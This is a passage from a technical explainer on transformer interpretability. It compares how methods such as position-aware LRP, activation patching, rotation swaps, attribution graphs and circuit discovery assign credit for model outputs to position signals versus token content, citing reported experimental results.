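The criticism of the earlier rules is correct for learned position vectors, because a method that reports only the token embedding's relevance leaves out the position vector's share. In three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer, position received 17%, 22% and 9% of the total relevance. In rotary models, the earlier rules lose none of the total, because they treat the rotation as a constant and pass all the relevance on to the query and key. Bakish and colleagues' proof of conservation for rotary encoding assumes that these rules conserve relevance. The disagreement over rotary models is therefore about how much of the total to assign to position.

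Assigning half the relevance to the rotation is a convention, like the equal Shapley split. The rotation gets half even in a slice that turns by a ten-thousandth of a radian per token, where removing it would hardly change the score at short distances. Keeping only the positive parts also breaks conservation. If e = 3, p = −1 and the relevance is 8, the token gets 12 and the position gets −4, so dropping the negative part leaves a total of 12 instead of 8.

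Bakish and colleagues tested their scores by masking tokens in order of relevance and recording how the output changed. The table gives their error measure for one of the test's two versions. A lower error means better scores. AttnLRP is the best earlier method.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
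| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 |

The combined scores beat AttnLRP in all four rows, though the gain on next-token prediction is only 3%. On TinyLlama, the combined method improved the error by 39%. Bakish and colleagues report 51%, but that is the figure for the position-only scores. In the other version of the test, the combined method did slightly worse than AttnLRP on TinyLlama (4.08 versus 4.03).

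These tests check whether a method ranks tokens well. They never change a token's position or rotation, so they can't establish what share of the output is due to position. The position-only scores can succeed by picking out important words without measuring the effect of position, because a rotation's relevance comes from the query and key it acts on, and these depend on the token.

Bakish and colleagues also construct a two-token example in which earlier rules give both tokens zero relevance, and they call this unfaithful. But all the weights applied to the tokens in that example are zero. Replacing either word would not change the output, so zero is the right relevance if the question is which words matter. The example also omits the softmax, and with one, the head would output the same vector regardless of the position signal.

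### Adding noise or swapping tokens

An intervention measures an actual change in output, but the result depends on what replaces the original vector. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two common replacements in GPT-2 small, which should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", at three times the usual spread of the embeddings. The other swapped that name for "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

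In the original sentences, the late heads that copy the answer gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. After the swap, they kept this pattern with the names exchanged. After the noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the values of the earlier heads that guide the copying heads recovered the whole difference between the two names' logits after the swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only half of it after the noise (0.49). So the noise both hid which name was repeated and disrupted the mechanism that uses this information.

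Adding noise to the embeddings can do the most damage near the input. Head 0.10, in the first layer, normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, it appeared to hurt the answer, and its attention to the earlier "John" mostly disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the noise affects such heads strongly because they receive the noisy embedding directly.

In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the input produced a clear peak in the importance of the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping tokens. The amount of noise also matters because, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the model can still answer correctly when the noise is slightly weaker than usual.

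Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens because the altered sentence is still ordinary text, but a swap only reveals the effects of what differs between the two sentences. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden can expose the components that distinguish the two, but not those that detect that the answer is a political leader. The result also depends on which token is swapped. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three copying heads, while changing the first two names found all of them with almost every technique. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first change traces the correct name or its position, while the second keeps the positions fixed and traces only the names.

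### Removing the position signal

There is no equally natural way to remove position. Setting GPT-2's position vectors to zero also strengthens the token's part of the input, because normalisation then divides by a smaller number. In the earlier example of a token vector of length 4 and a position vector of length 3, the token's part would grow from 0.80 to 1. Any change in the output could come from the missing position information or from the stronger token part.

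Replacing every position vector with the average one keeps the input closer to its usual size, but the average of points on a helix lies inside the coil rather than on it, so the model has never received that vector. Swapping two position vectors introduces no new vectors, and Yedidia's test, which averages small groups of rows, changes each row only slightly. Zhang and Nanda warn that ablations in general, like added noise, can put a model into states that did not occur in training.

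Researchers can instead remove the differences between tokens to isolate the effect of position. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) did this by replacing the names' embeddings with their average in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on sentences like the one about John and Mary. The first head's attention hardly changed, so that head relied mainly on position. The second head still favoured the position of the main clause's subject, but the paper concludes that this head normally combines position with content.

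Rotary encoding offers no single vector to remove, because every head in every layer applies its own rotations. Skipping the rotations isn't neutral either, because each query and key then get the score they would have at a distance of zero, so every token appears to be at the current position. Gelberg and colleagues' models needed further training after their rotations were removed, so the immediate effect of removal is weak evidence of what a model could learn to do without them.

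### Swapping rotations head by head

In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) replaced rotations instead of removing them in ESM2-8M, a protein model with six layers and eight million parameters, whose tokens are amino acids. Most proteins begin with methionine. When they hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, including random ones. A head in the last layer produces this prediction by attending to the start marker.

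The researchers then hid an amino acid inside the sequence, where the model never predicted methionine, and gave selected heads the rotation for the first position. They measured how often methionine became the top prediction, and how much of the gap between its logit and the strongest competitor's they recovered:

| Intervention | Methionine predicted (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
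| Rotation in the last-layer head alone | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Also in 3 earlier heads | 40.7 | 32.8 |
| Also in 12 earlier heads | 79.3 | 55.6 |
| Also in all 60 heads of layers 1, 4 and 5 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Last-layer head's whole query copied from the first position | 93.3 | 70.2 |

Position therefore reaches the prediction mainly through earlier heads, which build the query that the last head uses. Swapping the rotation in all 60 earlier heads recovers nearly as much as copying the finished query. But the gain from swapping a single head depends on which others are already swapped, so the gains aren't separate contributions.

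Another test of the last-layer head resembles the product example. When the researchers copied the query's content from the first position but kept the internal rotation, methionine became the top prediction in 34% of cases. Using the first position's rotation with the internal content gave 1%, and using both from the first position gave 93%. So 58 of the 93 percentage points appear only when content and rotation both come from the first position. The Shapley values would be 63 points for content and 30 for rotation, but "content" still wouldn't mean token identity, because the earlier heads built much of that content using their own rotations.

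Removing a rotation had different effects from applying the wrong one. At the first position, the model still predicted methionine when the hidden token's rotation was removed in any single layer, although methionine's logit fell. A rotation that belongs to another position pulls the query out of alignment with the start marker. Other components can also hide the effect of removing rotations. When Jedryszek and Crook isolated the methionine circuit, it predicted methionine at 41% of internal positions with rotations and at all of them without. The full model never predicted methionine at those positions, with or without rotations, because other circuits favoured other amino acids.

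They also tried to divide the change in the last-layer head's score between the query's length and its direction, which multiply each other. On average, length received 39% of the credit, but this ranged from 15% to 62% depending on which position's query was the reference. The experiment covers one prediction in a very small model that reads in both directions, so the percentages may not apply to large language models.

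### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace an output through many internal steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features. The graph for a prompt has a node for each token embedding, active feature and output logit, and for each part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Token embeddings have only outgoing edges.

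To make the edges additive, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation at their values for that prompt. The edge from one feature to another is then

edge = activity of the source × its total weight on the target

where the total weight covers all direct routes through attention heads and the residual stream. Each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. But the error nodes have no incoming edges either, so the graph doesn't trace any influence that a token has through them.

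In the product example, freezing the attention weight fixes position at 3, so the token gets all 6. The graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost none from "National". Ameisen and colleagues think that "National" acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same algorithm and notes that its direct effects are exact but exclude effects on attention patterns.

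Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, f_a at the query's position and g_b at the key's. Before the softmax, a head's score is then a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K g_b + terms for biases and errors

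They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so that a reader knows which heads' scores to examine.

Given a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it didn't explain why the model had attended to that name. Using the new method, the researchers found that the responsible heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in those heads' keys, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".

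The method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. It also leaves out position. Kamath and colleagues note that rotary encoding changes the score in ways that residual-stream features don't capture, and that position may matter when a text contains several names with titles. One could insert the rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, but each term would then depend on the distance between the tokens as well as on a pair of features. Recalculating the terms at other distances would show how much each one changes.

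### Circuits that distinguish positions

Circuit discovery is the search for a small set of connections that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic methods usually give each connection one score for the whole text. A connection that scores 100 at one position and −98 at another then gets a total of 2 and looks unimportant. Another that scores 5 at each of 30 positions gets 150, although it has no large effect anywhere.

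Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, with and without allowing scores to cancel across positions. The two rankings differed in 17% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 4% when they applied one ranking method to different subsets of the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that 7 to 13% of the total score cancelled across positions in a task with repeated text. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that cancellation occurs and depends on the task.

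Haklay and colleagues' method scores each connection separately at each position. For attention, it replaces a single query, key or value with its counterpart from another prompt and recalculates the head's output z. The estimated effect is

effect ≈ (z_new − z_old) · ∇_z M

where M measures how well the model does the task. Unlike an attribution graph, this calculation lets attention weights change when a query or key changes. The effect on M is still a linear approximation.

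To handle texts of different lengths, the position-aware method groups tokens by role, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. On a task about completing years, its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than ordinary circuits and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. But "position-aware" refers to where in the text a connection matters. A connection that matters only at the subject may carry only the subject's identity, so these circuits don't measure the contribution of the position signal.

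### Choosing a method for the question

The methods suit different questions, and each answer depends on something that the researcher has chosen or held fixed:

| Question | Method | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes if this word is another one? | Token swap | The alternative word |
| How do the tokens share a change in output? | Integrated gradients | The baseline and path |
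| How much relevance does a stated rule give to position? | Position-aware LRP | The rule for dividing products |
| Do these heads' rotations affect the prediction? | Rotation swap | The other position and the other heads |
| What information do the heads move? | Attribution graph | Fixed attention weights |
| Which features raise a head's score for a token? | Query-key attribution | The features, with position left out |
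| Where in the text does a connection matter? | Position-aware circuit discovery | The second prompt and the grouping of tokens |

For two specific tokens and two specific positions, a researcher can measure the effect of changing the token, the effect of changing the position signal, and their interaction separately, without having to divide the joint effect between them. This takes four runs: the original, one with only the token changed, one with only the position signal changed, and one with both changed. In the product example, starting from zero, changing the token alone adds 0, changing the position alone adds 0, and the interaction adds 6.
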